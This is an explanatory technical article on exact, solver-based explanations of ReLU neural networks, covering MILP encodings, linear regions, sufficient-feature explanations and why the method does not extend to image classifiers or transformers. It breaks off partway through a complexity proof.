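# Why exact, solver-based explanations of neural networks do not extend to image and language models, and what can be used instead

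## What is an exact explanation of a neural network, and what is said to limit it?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain the outputs of machine-learning models in terms people can use. Most of its methods produce estimates by running a model on many slightly altered inputs and summarising the results. A smaller group of methods translates a trained neural network into equations and inequalities, then uses an optimisation program called a solver to prove statements about the network that hold for every input in a chosen range. These statements are called exact explanations. They work well for small networks whose inputs mean something to a person, such as an age or a connection speed. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (Dethise and Canini, 2024) presents one such method and states without qualification that it does not apply to models that recognise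 images or generate text. How firm that limit is depends first on what an exact explanation contains.

### Networks as piecewise linear functions

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In the networks that exact methods handle, this function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Exact methods start from the trained network, whose weights and biases no longer change.

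The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each possible class. Each unit outputs a score, often called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves softmax out when only the predicted class matters.

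An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score for each label. For MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, it takes 784 numbers and outputs ten scores. A transformer language model, the type of network behind ChatGPT, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a list of numbers, mixes information between positions through a mechanism called attention, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model picks the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

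A network with no nonlinear steps would be one big linear formula, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. (The strict term is "affine", since the formulas include a constant, but the literature mostly uses "linear".) ReLUs make the network nonlinear, but only in a very limited way, because each one either copies its total (on) or outputs zero (off). Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is again a single linear formula.

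The algebra is short for a network with one hidden layer. Let x be the input, W₁ and b₁ the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and W₂ and b₂ those of the output layer. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For all inputs that share this pattern, the output is

y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

which has the form y = Tx + t. Deeper networks only need more substitutions of the same sort. The on-off pattern is the activation state, and the set of inputs that share it is a linear region.

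A small example from Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, makes this concrete. It has two inputs and three ReLUs:

- a = max(0, 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6)
- b = max(0, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8)
- c = max(0, 3x₂ − 5)

Suppose a final unit adds the outputs of the three ReLUs, a, b and c. At the input (1, 1), a and b are on and c is off, so the output is 1.4x₁ − 2.6x₂ + 5.4, and this formula holds until a ReLU switches. At (1, 2), a is off and b and c are on, so the formula is −0.9x₁ + 2.3x₂ − 0.2. Raising x₂ therefore lowers the output near (1, 1) but raises it near (1, 2). Three ReLUs allow eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur here because no input turns all three off. The network is therefore seven linear formulas, each of which applies in its own region of the plane.

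### Two kinds of exact explanation

That list of formulas is one kind of exact explanation. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that any classifier of this type is mathematically equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each responsible for one convex polytope (a flat-sided region without dents) in the input space. They called this equivalence "exactness".

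Dethise and Canini also require an explanation to be complete. The user picks an analysis region R, such as a range for each input. The explanation is then a list of pairs (hₖ, Aₖ), where hₖ is a linear formula and Aₖ is the region in which the network computes exactly that formula. Together, the regions Aₖ must fill R. A user can read from the list how each input affects the output at any point of R, or find every point in R that leads to a given decision. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) arrange much the same information as a tree of yes-or-no tests that computes the same function as the network.

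The other kind concerns a single prediction, and it asks which inputs were enough to settle it. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old, and for whom a network predicts flu. If the network predicts flu for every patient with a sneeze and a headache, whatever their weight and age, then those two features are a sufficient-feature explanation. The literature also calls it an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the formal condition. Let v be the input, c the predicted class, κ the classifier and X a set of features. X is sufficient if

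for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Under this condition, the set of all features is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation. The definition therefore usually also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva's smallest neural example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and predicts class 1 whenever max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) is above zero. For the input (1, 0), x₁ = 1 is sufficient by itself. For (1, 1), either x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1 is sufficient by itself, so the prediction has two equally correct minimal explanations.

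A minimal explanation also need not be the smallest. For the expression max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5) and the input (1, 1, 1), the set containing only x₁ is minimal, and so is the larger set containing x₂ and x₃. *FAME* (2026), a paper on computing such explanations, uses "minimum" only for a set with the fewest features.

The guarantee depends on how much the remaining features may change. Gomes and colleagues let each one take any value in its full range. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, let each one change by at most a small amount epsilon, the perturbation radius, from its original value. A set that is sufficient for a small epsilon may fail for a larger one, so a sufficient-feature explanation is incomplete unless it states the range. It is also weaker than the list of formulas, because the scores may change as long as the predicted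 class stays the same. Other forms fall in between, such as the guarantees that Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) derive in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, which hold throughout continuous areas of the input space.

Both kinds differ from the explanations that most practitioners use. LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools, query a model on samples related to one input and produce a score for each feature. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. This can mislead when the slope changes within the sampled range. In the three-ReLU network above, with x₁ held at 1 and x₂ running from 0.6 to 2.6, the slope is −2.6 over nearly half of the range and +2.3 over nearly half, with a short stretch of −0.7 between. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced samples from that range has a slope of about −0.2, which wrongly suggests that x₂ hardly matters. A narrower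 sample would have done better, but the user can't tell from the fitted line how narrow it needed to be, whereas the exact list includes the borders where the slope changes.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Marques-Silva points to an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Monke and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and other common methods with their exact tree on problems with known answers, and only the tree's feature scores matched those answers. They concede that "importance" has several reasonable meanings, so some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things.

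### What "exact" covers

An exact explanation is a proof about one network with one set of weights. It holds only for inputs inside the stated region, and it no longer applies if someone retrains the network.

An exact explanation also holds only up to the precision of the arithmetic. Dethise and Canini run their solver at a precision of 10⁻⁸ and regard the remaining error as negligible. But "exact" in this literature almost always refers to an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, and its results can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in theory but misbehave on particular hardware. Every verifier they tested (a program that tries to prove properties of networks) gave wrong results on these networks, though an attacker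 would have to design such a network on purpose.

An exact explanation is not necessarily easy to understand. Dethise and Canini admit that the raw coefficients of their formulas "lack ease of interpretation", partly because the coefficients depend on units. A length in millimetres gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres. They therefore multiply each coefficient by the range of its feature, so that a larger weight means a larger possible effect on the output. This helps with units but does not reduce the number of formulas. Monke and colleagues call their exact trees "possibly too complex to understand" and summarise them as feature scores.

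The exactness of an explanation also has no bearing on whether the prediction is right. If a network diagnoses flu in someone with a broken arm, an exact method will find the features that guarantee the wrong diagnosis. That can be very useful to whoever has to fix the network, but it gives the patient no reason to trust the diagnosis.

### Three reasons for the limit

Section V of Dethise and Canini's paper states, "Our approach is not applicable to computer vision or language models." No argument accompanies the sentence, but the surrounding text and the method suggest three possible reasons: the computation scales poorly, the inputs must be intelligible, and every layer must be piecewise linear. Each reason needs its own test, because one may apply to a model when the others do not.

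The claim about scale concerns the mixed-integer linear program (MILP) given to the solver. A MILP is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each ReLU. Dethise and Canini write that their method fails to scale to large models, such as those used for image classification. They target applications that use networks of 2 to 12 layers, and their examples take from seconds to a few minutes.

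Whether a network is too large to explain exactly depends on the kind of explanation, the particular network and the time allowed. Dethise and Canini name no size at which their method stops working, and they observe that networks of similar complexity can differ greatly in solving time. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods for finding optimal sufficient-feature explanations struggled beyond tens of nonlinear activations, whereas their own algorithm produces meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands. They achieved this partly by relaxing the definition, with a separate category for features that the verifier could not settle in time. Their progress does not automatically extend to Dethise and Canini's method, because finding sufficient features for one prediction is a different task from listing every linear formula in a region.

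The assumption that inputs are intelligible is a different kind of limit, because faster computers can't remove it. An engineer can use the fact that a video player's decision depends on how many seconds of video are in its buffer, but it is much less clear how anyone would use a coefficient for the brightness of the 312th pixel. Dethise and Canini call intelligible features a necessary condition for explanations of trained models to be useful at all. If they are right, an explanation in terms of pixels could be exact and still not be useful, and a LIME score for the same pixel would have the same problem.

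The requirement of piecewise linear layers does not rule out image classifiers made of convolutions and ReLUs. Convolution, the standard operation in many image classifiers, is linear because it applies the same small set of weights to each patch of a picture. One of Dethise and Canini's examples, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video, has a convolutional layer. Image classifiers of this kind may still do badly on scale or on meaning.

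A transformer does not meet this requirement because it is not piecewise linear. Its attention layers use softmax, which is built from exponentials, and later layers depend on the actual values that softmax produces. Softmax at the end of a network is not a problem, because only the order of the scores matters there. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) defines as subtracting the mean of a list of numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, before a final rescaling. This is not piecewise linear either. Dethise and Canini do not make this argument for language models, but it follows from what their method needs, and it applies to a transformer of any size. One could replace each curved function with many short straight pieces, which Monke and colleagues consider for activation functions other than ReLU. They note that the result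 is then an approximation, and that the number of linear regions may rise so far that their conversion into a tree is no longer feasible.

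## How does a solver compute an exact explanation of a small network?

If every layer of a network is piecewise linear, a program can translate the network into linear constraints and pass them to a solver. A question about the network then becomes an extra constraint. To check whether a patient with a sneeze and a headache could get a diagnosis other than flu, the program fixes those two inputs, leaves the others free and requires the output to be a different diagnosis. The solver either finds such a patient or proves that none exists. The program computes both kinds of exact explanation, the list of linear formulas and the set of sufficient features, by running many such queries.

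### Encoding a ReLU

Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, set out the encoding that much of the later work on exact explanations uses. (They did not claim to have invented it, because another group had independently used a similar model to count linear regions.)

Take a single ReLU with inputs x, weights w and bias b. Let y be its output, and let s, the slack, be the amount that the ReLU removes when the total is negative. Then

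w·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

A total of 2 should give y = 2 and s = 0, and a total of −3 should give y = 0 and s = 3. The equation alone does not ensure this. A total of 2 also fits y = 3 and s = 1, or y = 7 and s = 5. At least one of the two variables has to be zero, and a binary variable z enforces this:

- if z = 1, then s = 0 (the ReLU is on)
- if z = 0, then y = 0 (the ReLU is off)

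This is Dethise and Canini's notation. Fischetti and Jo use 1 for off and 0 for on, which doesn't change the result.

Each ReLU in a layer has one such group of constraints, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. (The encoding would not work during training, when the weights vary too, because a varying weight times a varying input is not linear.) The encoding can also include other common operations, such as averaging a group of values or picking the largest. Averaging is linear, and picking the largest takes one binary variable for each value in the group.

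If the input is a single point, the constraints determine every neuron's value, so the solver only repeats the network's computation. The encoding becomes useful when the input values can vary within ranges, because one proof then covers every input in those ranges.

Solvers convert the on/off rules into ordinary inequalities, y ≤ M⁺z and s ≤ M⁻(1 − z), where M⁺ and M⁻ are upper limits on y and s. Any limits that are high enough give correct answers, but tight ones make the solver much faster. Fischetti and Jo computed tight limits in advance by solving two small problems for each ReLU, layer by layer. They tested these limits on networks that recognize handwritten digits, using the solver to find the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong answer. For a network with 46 ReLUs in four hidden layers, the tight limits cut the average time from 158.5 to 12.1 seconds. For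 one with 70 ReLUs in five hidden layers, they raised the share of runs that finished within five minutes from 7% to 67%.

### Listing every linear formula

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to explain by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, so that the analysis region is the unit square. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, the constraints are

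- x₁ + x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁
- x₁ − x₂ = y₂ − s₂
- f = y₁ − y₂

together with the on/off rules for z₁ and z₂. The procedure of Dethise and Canini then runs as follows:

1. The solver finds any input in the analysis region, along with values for all the other variables. The values of the z variables are the activation state.
2. The program adds a constraint that blocks this state.
3. The solver runs again, and the first two steps repeat until it proves that no solution remains.
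4. For each state, the program works out the linear formula and the region where it applies.
5. The program scales the weights by the ranges of the features.

Suppose the solver first returns the point (0.9, 0.6). There the first ReLU outputs 0.5 and the second 0.3, so both are on and the state is (1, 1). The inequality (1 − z₁) + (1 − z₂) ≥ 1 excludes only this state. The next solution might be (0.5, 0.9), with only the first ReLU on, then (0.5, 0.1), with only the second on, and then (0.1, 0.5), with both off. On the fifth run the solver proves that no other state is possible. Sampling could not prove this, even if it found the same four states.

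Each activation state gives its formula by substitution. With both ReLUs on, f is (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 2x₂ − 1. The state also determines the region, because a ReLU is on only where its total is at least zero. In deeper networks, the program first has to rewrite the totals of later layers in terms of the original inputs. The four regions here are triangles that meet in the middle of the square:

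| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Region | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| on | off | top: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | bottom: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| on | on | right: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ − 1 |

Neighbouring formulas agree on the border between them, so it does not matter which region a border point belongs to.

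At (0.9, 0.6), the weight of x₁ is zero because raising x₁ raises both ReLUs by the same amount, and their effects on the output cancel. With x₂ fixed at 0.6, the region covers x₁ from 0.6 to 1, so the output is constant over that range. The weight of x₁ is 1 when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and zero again below 0.4.

Scaling changes nothing here because both inputs have a range of length 1. For inputs with no natural limits, Dethise and Canini instead multiply by the feature's standard deviation in sample data.

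For a classifier, the same method can map which inputs give each class the highest score. The program adds constraints that require one class's score to be the highest, and it blocks pairs of an activation state and a top class instead of states alone. It can also subtract the runner-up's formula from the top class's, which gives another linear formula whose weights show which features favour the top class over the runner-up.

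For such queries, the solver can ignore a softmax in the last layer and compare the scores that go into it. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides every result by the same sum, so it preserves their order. This works only for questions about order. With three or more classes, for example, whether the top probability exceeds 0.9 is not a linear condition on the scores.

### Case studies

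The largest example in Dethise and Canini's paper is Pensieve, a neural network that picks the bitrate for the next piece of a streamed video. It has 25 inputs, including recent network speeds and the seconds of video in the buffer. Its two hidden layers have 768 and 128 ReLU units, and it chooses among six bitrates from 300 to 4300 Kbps. Dethise and Canini varied only the buffer and the measured network speed and held the other 23 inputs at their average values, which greatly reduces the number of activation states the solver has to find.

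The resulting map looks sensible, since the chosen bitrate never falls when the buffer or the speed rises. But the bitrate jumps from 750 straight to 1850 Kbps, and no input between those two regions leads to 1200 Kbps. A sampled map could have suggested this gap, but only the exact map rules out a thin strip of 1200 Kbps between the sample points. This result holds only for this slice, and Pensieve may well choose 1200 Kbps when the other 23 inputs have different values. The map also doesn't show whether the jump is a fault or a reasonable policy.

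Another test used a function with known rules and five inputs between 0 and 1. Which rule applies depends on whether x₁ and x₂ are above or below 0.5. For example, if x₁ is below and x₂ above, the output is x₅. If both are above, it is the average of x₂, x₃ and x₄. Dethise and Canini trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs on this function. They then listed the network's formulas for all values of x₁ and x₂, with the other inputs at 0.5, and ranked the five inputs by weight in each region. The ranks mostly matched the rules, but in several regions an input that the rule doesn't use ranked above one that it does. Because the formulas are exact, these mismatches must come from the network, which had learned the function imperfectly, whereas with an approximate explanation they could also have come from the explanation.

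On the same network, Dethise and Canini gave LIME and SHAP as much time as the exact method had needed. In that time, LIME and SHAP produced estimates at random points, whereas the exact method had covered the whole square. Dethise and Canini also explained a single point 200 times. The weights from LIME and SHAP varied, while the exact weights did not. This comparison measured how far each method strayed from its own average, so it shows that LIME and SHAP are unstable but not how large their errors are. A method that gave the same wrong answer every time would also have scored perfectly. Equal time is also a debatable standard, as Dethise and Canini acknowledge. The longer the solver takes on a network, the more points the sampling methods can cover.

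Explanations based on sampling can also be fooled. Someone can train a network to give innocent-looking outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and different outputs on real ones. Dethise and Canini applied their exact method to such a network, trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, and read off the weights of all 11 features in each region. The trick does not work on their method because the method takes the weights from the network itself.

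Their use of the formulas to choose features is less convincing. They average each feature's weight over all regions, in proportion to each region's volume, and keep the features with the highest averages. On a credit dataset, test accuracy fell from 74.0% with all 24 features to 68.4% with the top 12, barely above the 68.0% with a single feature. They do not compare this with any other way of choosing features. The formula they print also adds positive and negative weights, so opposite effects cancel. In the two-input example, each triangle covers a quarter of the square, and the weights of x₁ are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The average for x₁ is therefore zero, although x₁ affects the output in half of the square.

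Finding all the activation states takes most of the running time. Dethise and Canini report only an overall range of seconds to a few minutes, not a time for each network, so it is unclear how long Pensieve, with its 896 ReLUs, takes even on a two-input slice.

### Finding the features that settle a prediction

The second kind of explanation does not need the list of formulas. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute a sufficient set of features by deletion:

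1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask the solver for an input that matches all the features still fixed but gets a different prediction.
4. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next feature, until each has had its turn.

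With more than two classes, the prediction could change to any of several others, and the constraints have to allow for all of them. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) does this with a binary variable for each class other than the predicted one. When the variable equals 1, that class's score must be at least as high as the predicted class's score. Another constraint requires at least one of these variables to equal 1.

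The algorithm calls the solver once per feature. This single pass produces a minimal explanation, because if freeing a feature could change the prediction at some stage, it could still do so later, when more features are free.

If the network in the two-input example classifies a point as yes whenever f ≥ 0, it classifies (0.9, 0.6) as yes, because f is 0.2 there. The program first frees x₁ and keeps x₂ at 0.6. The output is then 0 for x₁ up to 0.4, rises to 0.2 as x₁ reaches 0.6, and stays there. Since it is never negative, x₁ can stay free. Next the program frees x₂ as well. The solver can now return (1, 0), where f is −1, so x₂ must stay fixed at 0.6. The explanation is therefore {x₂}, and freeing x₂ first gives the same result.

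The feature that drops out here also has a weight of zero, but that is partly a coincidence. Suppose the network classified an input as "yes" only when f > 0. With x₂ still at 0.6, lowering x₁ to 0.2 would bring the output to exactly 0 and change the answer to "no". The explanation would then need both features, even though the weight of x₁ at (0.9, 0.6) is still zero. This is because the weight describes only small changes around that point, while a sufficient set has to hold over the full range of every free feature.

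### Wider guarantees and counterfactuals

A sufficient set fixes each of its features at a single value, which is often needlessly strict. Rocha Filho and colleagues use the same constraints to widen each value into a range. Their program uses the solver to find the nearest higher value at which the prediction can change, ends the range just before it, and then does the same in the other direction. In the example with f ≥ 0, no value of x₂ between 0.5 and 1 can make the output negative, so the guarantee covers that whole range instead of only x₂ = 0.6.

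When an explanation includes several features, widening the range of one as far as possible can prevent the next from being widened at all. A second version of the method first widens every range part of the way, then extends them all as far as possible. In tests on 12 datasets, its explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than those of the first version but took 55.65% longer to compute.

Separate ranges for each feature still can't express a trade-off between features. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues give an example in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* with three inputs that each run from 0 to 4. Fixing x₁ at 1 and x₃ at 3 guarantees the class. Letting x₁ range from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4 also guarantees it, and covers three sixteenths of the input space. But the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is also sufficient, and covers half of the space.

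The solver can also find what would have to change for the prediction to be different. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a method that first finds a minimal set of features whose change can flip the prediction. It then runs the deletion algorithm on the changed input to find which other features must stay fixed. In the two-input example, where the answer is yes when f ≥ 0, lowering x₂ from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the output to −0.6, so the answer becomes no. But if x₁ then fell to 0.1, the output would be 0 and the answer would be yes again. The full explanation is therefore "change x₂ to 0.2 and keep x₁ at 0.9".

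### How large the explanations are

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm in 2018 on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, covering subjects such as breast cancer, heart disease and votes in the US Congress. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. Computing an explanation took less than a second on average for every dataset, and 2.75 seconds at most.

The explanations were not always short. On average they kept 60.5% of the features, and some predictions needed all of them. They averaged fewer than 5 of the 16 features for the congressional votes, but 19 of 32 for a dataset on back pain. An explanation that 19 measurements together guarantee a diagnosis is correct but hard for a doctor to use.

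Searching for the smallest set instead of a minimal one helped little. On the breast cancer dataset, the average set shrank from 5.15 features to 4.86, and the average time doubled. On three of the 12 datasets, the search did not finish within the limit of 30 minutes per dataset. In the worst case, the number of solver calls it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

The 2026 study of counterfactuals used the same encoding to explain 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets, made by networks with 7 to 60 inputs and hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Half of the counterfactual explanations took less than 0.08 seconds each, and the slowest took almost 28 seconds. On average, two features had to change, and about 20 others had to stay fixed for the guarantee to hold. Ordinary sufficient-feature explanations contained 19.7 features on average, compared with 9.0 for tree-based models of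 the same data, so the length of an explanation depends on the model as well as the data.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried small networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, using each image's 784 pixels as features. Computing one explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and no search for a smallest set of pixels finished within an hour. Later tools such as VeriX use specialised verifiers for images.

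### Recent speed-ups

Researchers have since tried to make the solver's work easier without giving up exactness. The simplest idea is to write the constraints differently. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, adapted an encoding that has no slack variable and relies on a known lower limit L and upper limit U for the total of each ReLU:

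- y ≥ w·x + b
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ Uz
- y ≤ w·x + b − L(1 − z)

If z = 1, the first and last lines force y to equal the total. If z = 0, the second and third force y to be zero. This saves one variable and one constraint per ReLU.

Gomes and colleagues try to avoid solver calls. Before each one, their program uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's output scores over the allowed input ranges. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the program drops the feature from the explanation without calling the solver. In the two-input example, with x₂ at 0.6 and x₁ free, the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.6 and the second something between 0 and 0.4, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.4 for their difference. The true minimum is 0, but the bound is looser because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as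 independent when both depend on x₁. The check is therefore inconclusive, and the program has to call the solver.

Even then, if the intervals show that a ReLU is always on or always off, the program can drop that ReLU's binary variable. In the tests by Gomes and colleagues, this removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, get a similar effect by cutting the range of a feature in half and treating each half separately. In the example, if x₁ runs from 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU is always off and the output cannot be negative. If x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1, the first ReLU is always on, and only the second needs a binary variable. If the prediction cannot change in either half, the feature can be left out of the explanation. If it can change in one half, the feature has to stay, and the program can skip the other half. Cutting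 another feature doubles the number of pieces, so Queiroz and colleagues cut at most three features.

All three papers come from the same Brazilian institute, and all three test small networks:

| Source | Inputs | Networks | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | 9 to 32 | two hidden layers of 20 units | up to 16% less in total |
| Gomes and colleagues | 4 to 784 | 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 units | up to 89% less, but more for the smallest networks |
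| Queiroz and colleagues | 9 to 25 | 2 to 4 hidden layers of 16 units | up to 40% less with four hidden layers, but more with two |

The new encoding mainly speeds up building the constraints, which happens once per network. Computing each explanation took about as long as before, so the benefit shrinks as a user explains more predictions.

The largest saving was 89%, from about 19 seconds per explanation to 2, for a network with six layers of 12 units that classifies low-resolution digits. On the full-size MNIST digits, the largest reduction was from about 7.6 minutes per picture to 2.1, for a network with six layers of 8 units. These total times are safer to rely on than the solver times that Gomes and colleagues also report. They give a total of 0.13 seconds of solver time for all 20 MNIST pictures, which seems too little, because interval arithmetic can show that a pixel is unnecessary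 but not that it is necessary, so every pixel kept in an explanation needs a solver call.

Slicing helped most on two datasets, one of Australian credit applications and one about heart disease. On the credit data, it cut the total time for a network with four hidden layers from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds. On a third dataset, it never removed a binary variable, and it made the computation slower for the network with four hidden layers. Queiroz and colleagues picked the features to slice at random, so a better choice might help more.

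Extra layers add much more time than any of these techniques save. Without slicing, the computation on the same credit data took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. The two extra layers, with 32 ReLUs between them, made it about 190 times slower. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) puts the practical limit of the full encoding at hundreds of ReLUs whose state is undecided, beyond which even powerful commercial solvers generally fail to produce accurate bounds.

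## Why does the search grow out of reach as networks get larger?

Exact explanation slows down on larger networks for four reasons. The list of linear formulas can become too long to write out, a single solver query can be hard, and an explanation needs many queries. The bounds that let a solver skip most cases also get weaker in deeper networks and over wider input ranges. A better solver can reduce the time spent on queries but not the number of formulas.

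### Counting linear regions

On a two-dimensional slice of the input space, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a straight line. The linear regions are the pieces into which these lines cut the slice. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the first line adds one region, the second at most two, the third at most three, and so on. One hidden layer of N ReLUs therefore gives at most

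1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. For three ReLUs the limit is seven, which the example with a, b and c reaches. For 896 ReLUs, as many as Pensieve has, it is 401,857. For 230,000, roughly the number in an MNIST classifier that De Palma and colleagues use, it is about 26 billion. A solver that found one region per second would need almost five days to list 401,857 regions and more than 800 years to list 26 billion.

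Both of those networks have more than one hidden layer, which raises the limit on the number of regions. A second layer can divide each of the first layer's regions differently, because the first layer computes a different linear formula in each one. Pensieve's first layer of 768 ReLUs can make up to 295,297 regions on a slice, and its second layer of 128 can cut each of them into up to 8,257 pieces, for a total of about 2.4 billion. The true number in Dethise and Canini's case study must be far lower, since none of their examples took more than a few minutes.

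An artificial example in the survey by Huchette and colleagues shows how fast depth can multiply regions. The network has a single input between 0 and 1, and its first layer combines four ReLUs into a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, twice. The second layer applies the same zigzag to the first layer's output, which splits each of the four slopes into four. Ten such layers contain only 40 ReLUs but produce 4¹⁰ regions, just over a million, while a single layer of 40 ReLUs could produce at most 41.

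The number of inputs that vary matters even more. For one hidden layer and d varying inputs, the limit is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i ReLUs out of N. If all 25 of Pensieve's inputs could vary and its 896 ReLUs were in one layer, the limit would rise from 401,857 to about 3 × 10⁴⁸. Once there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the sum equals 2ᴺ, which is the number of all possible on/off patterns. No network with N ReLUs can have more regions than that, whatever its depth.

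Real networks seem to have far fewer regions than these limits allow. One reason is that a layer with few active ReLUs limits how much the next layer can divide the input space. If every ReLU in the first layer is off throughout a region, that layer gives the same output for every input in the region, so no later layer can divide it. Huchette and colleagues also describe two results by Hanin and Rolnick about networks with the random weights that training usually starts from. Along a straight line through the input space, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, however many layers they form. With d varying inputs and N ReLUs, where N is greater than d, the average grows no faster than (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on the network's weights. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions on lines and two-dimensional slices, and argued that training is unlikely to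 raise the numbers much. Dethise and Canini likewise write that a network can reach far fewer activation states than the number possible, though they give no counts.

This helps with slices, but much less with a complete explanation of an image classifier, because the average still contains N to the power d, and for MNIST d is 784. For a network with fewer ReLUs than pixels, the theoretical average is no better than 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs. Several studies in the same survey also found that in sufficiently expressive networks, each training example usually lies in its own region. Even a list that covered only the training images would then need about one formula per image.

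Counting the regions without listing them is somewhat easier. Approximate methods are about ten times faster than exact counting and give a lower limit that is probably correct. But an approximate count doesn't provide the formulas, so a user can only learn from it that the list would be too long.

### The difficulty of a single query

A sufficient-feature explanation avoids the list, but it still depends on solver queries. Each query checks whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions produces an output that meets another. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

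Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original proof that the problem is in NP used the input itself as the evidence, but didn't rule out that the input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation state instead. Once someone has guessed which ReLUs are on, only a linear program remains, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

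Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. But k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ guesses, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and 10¹⁸ for 60. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a single linear program answers the query if the network has no ReLUs.

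The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

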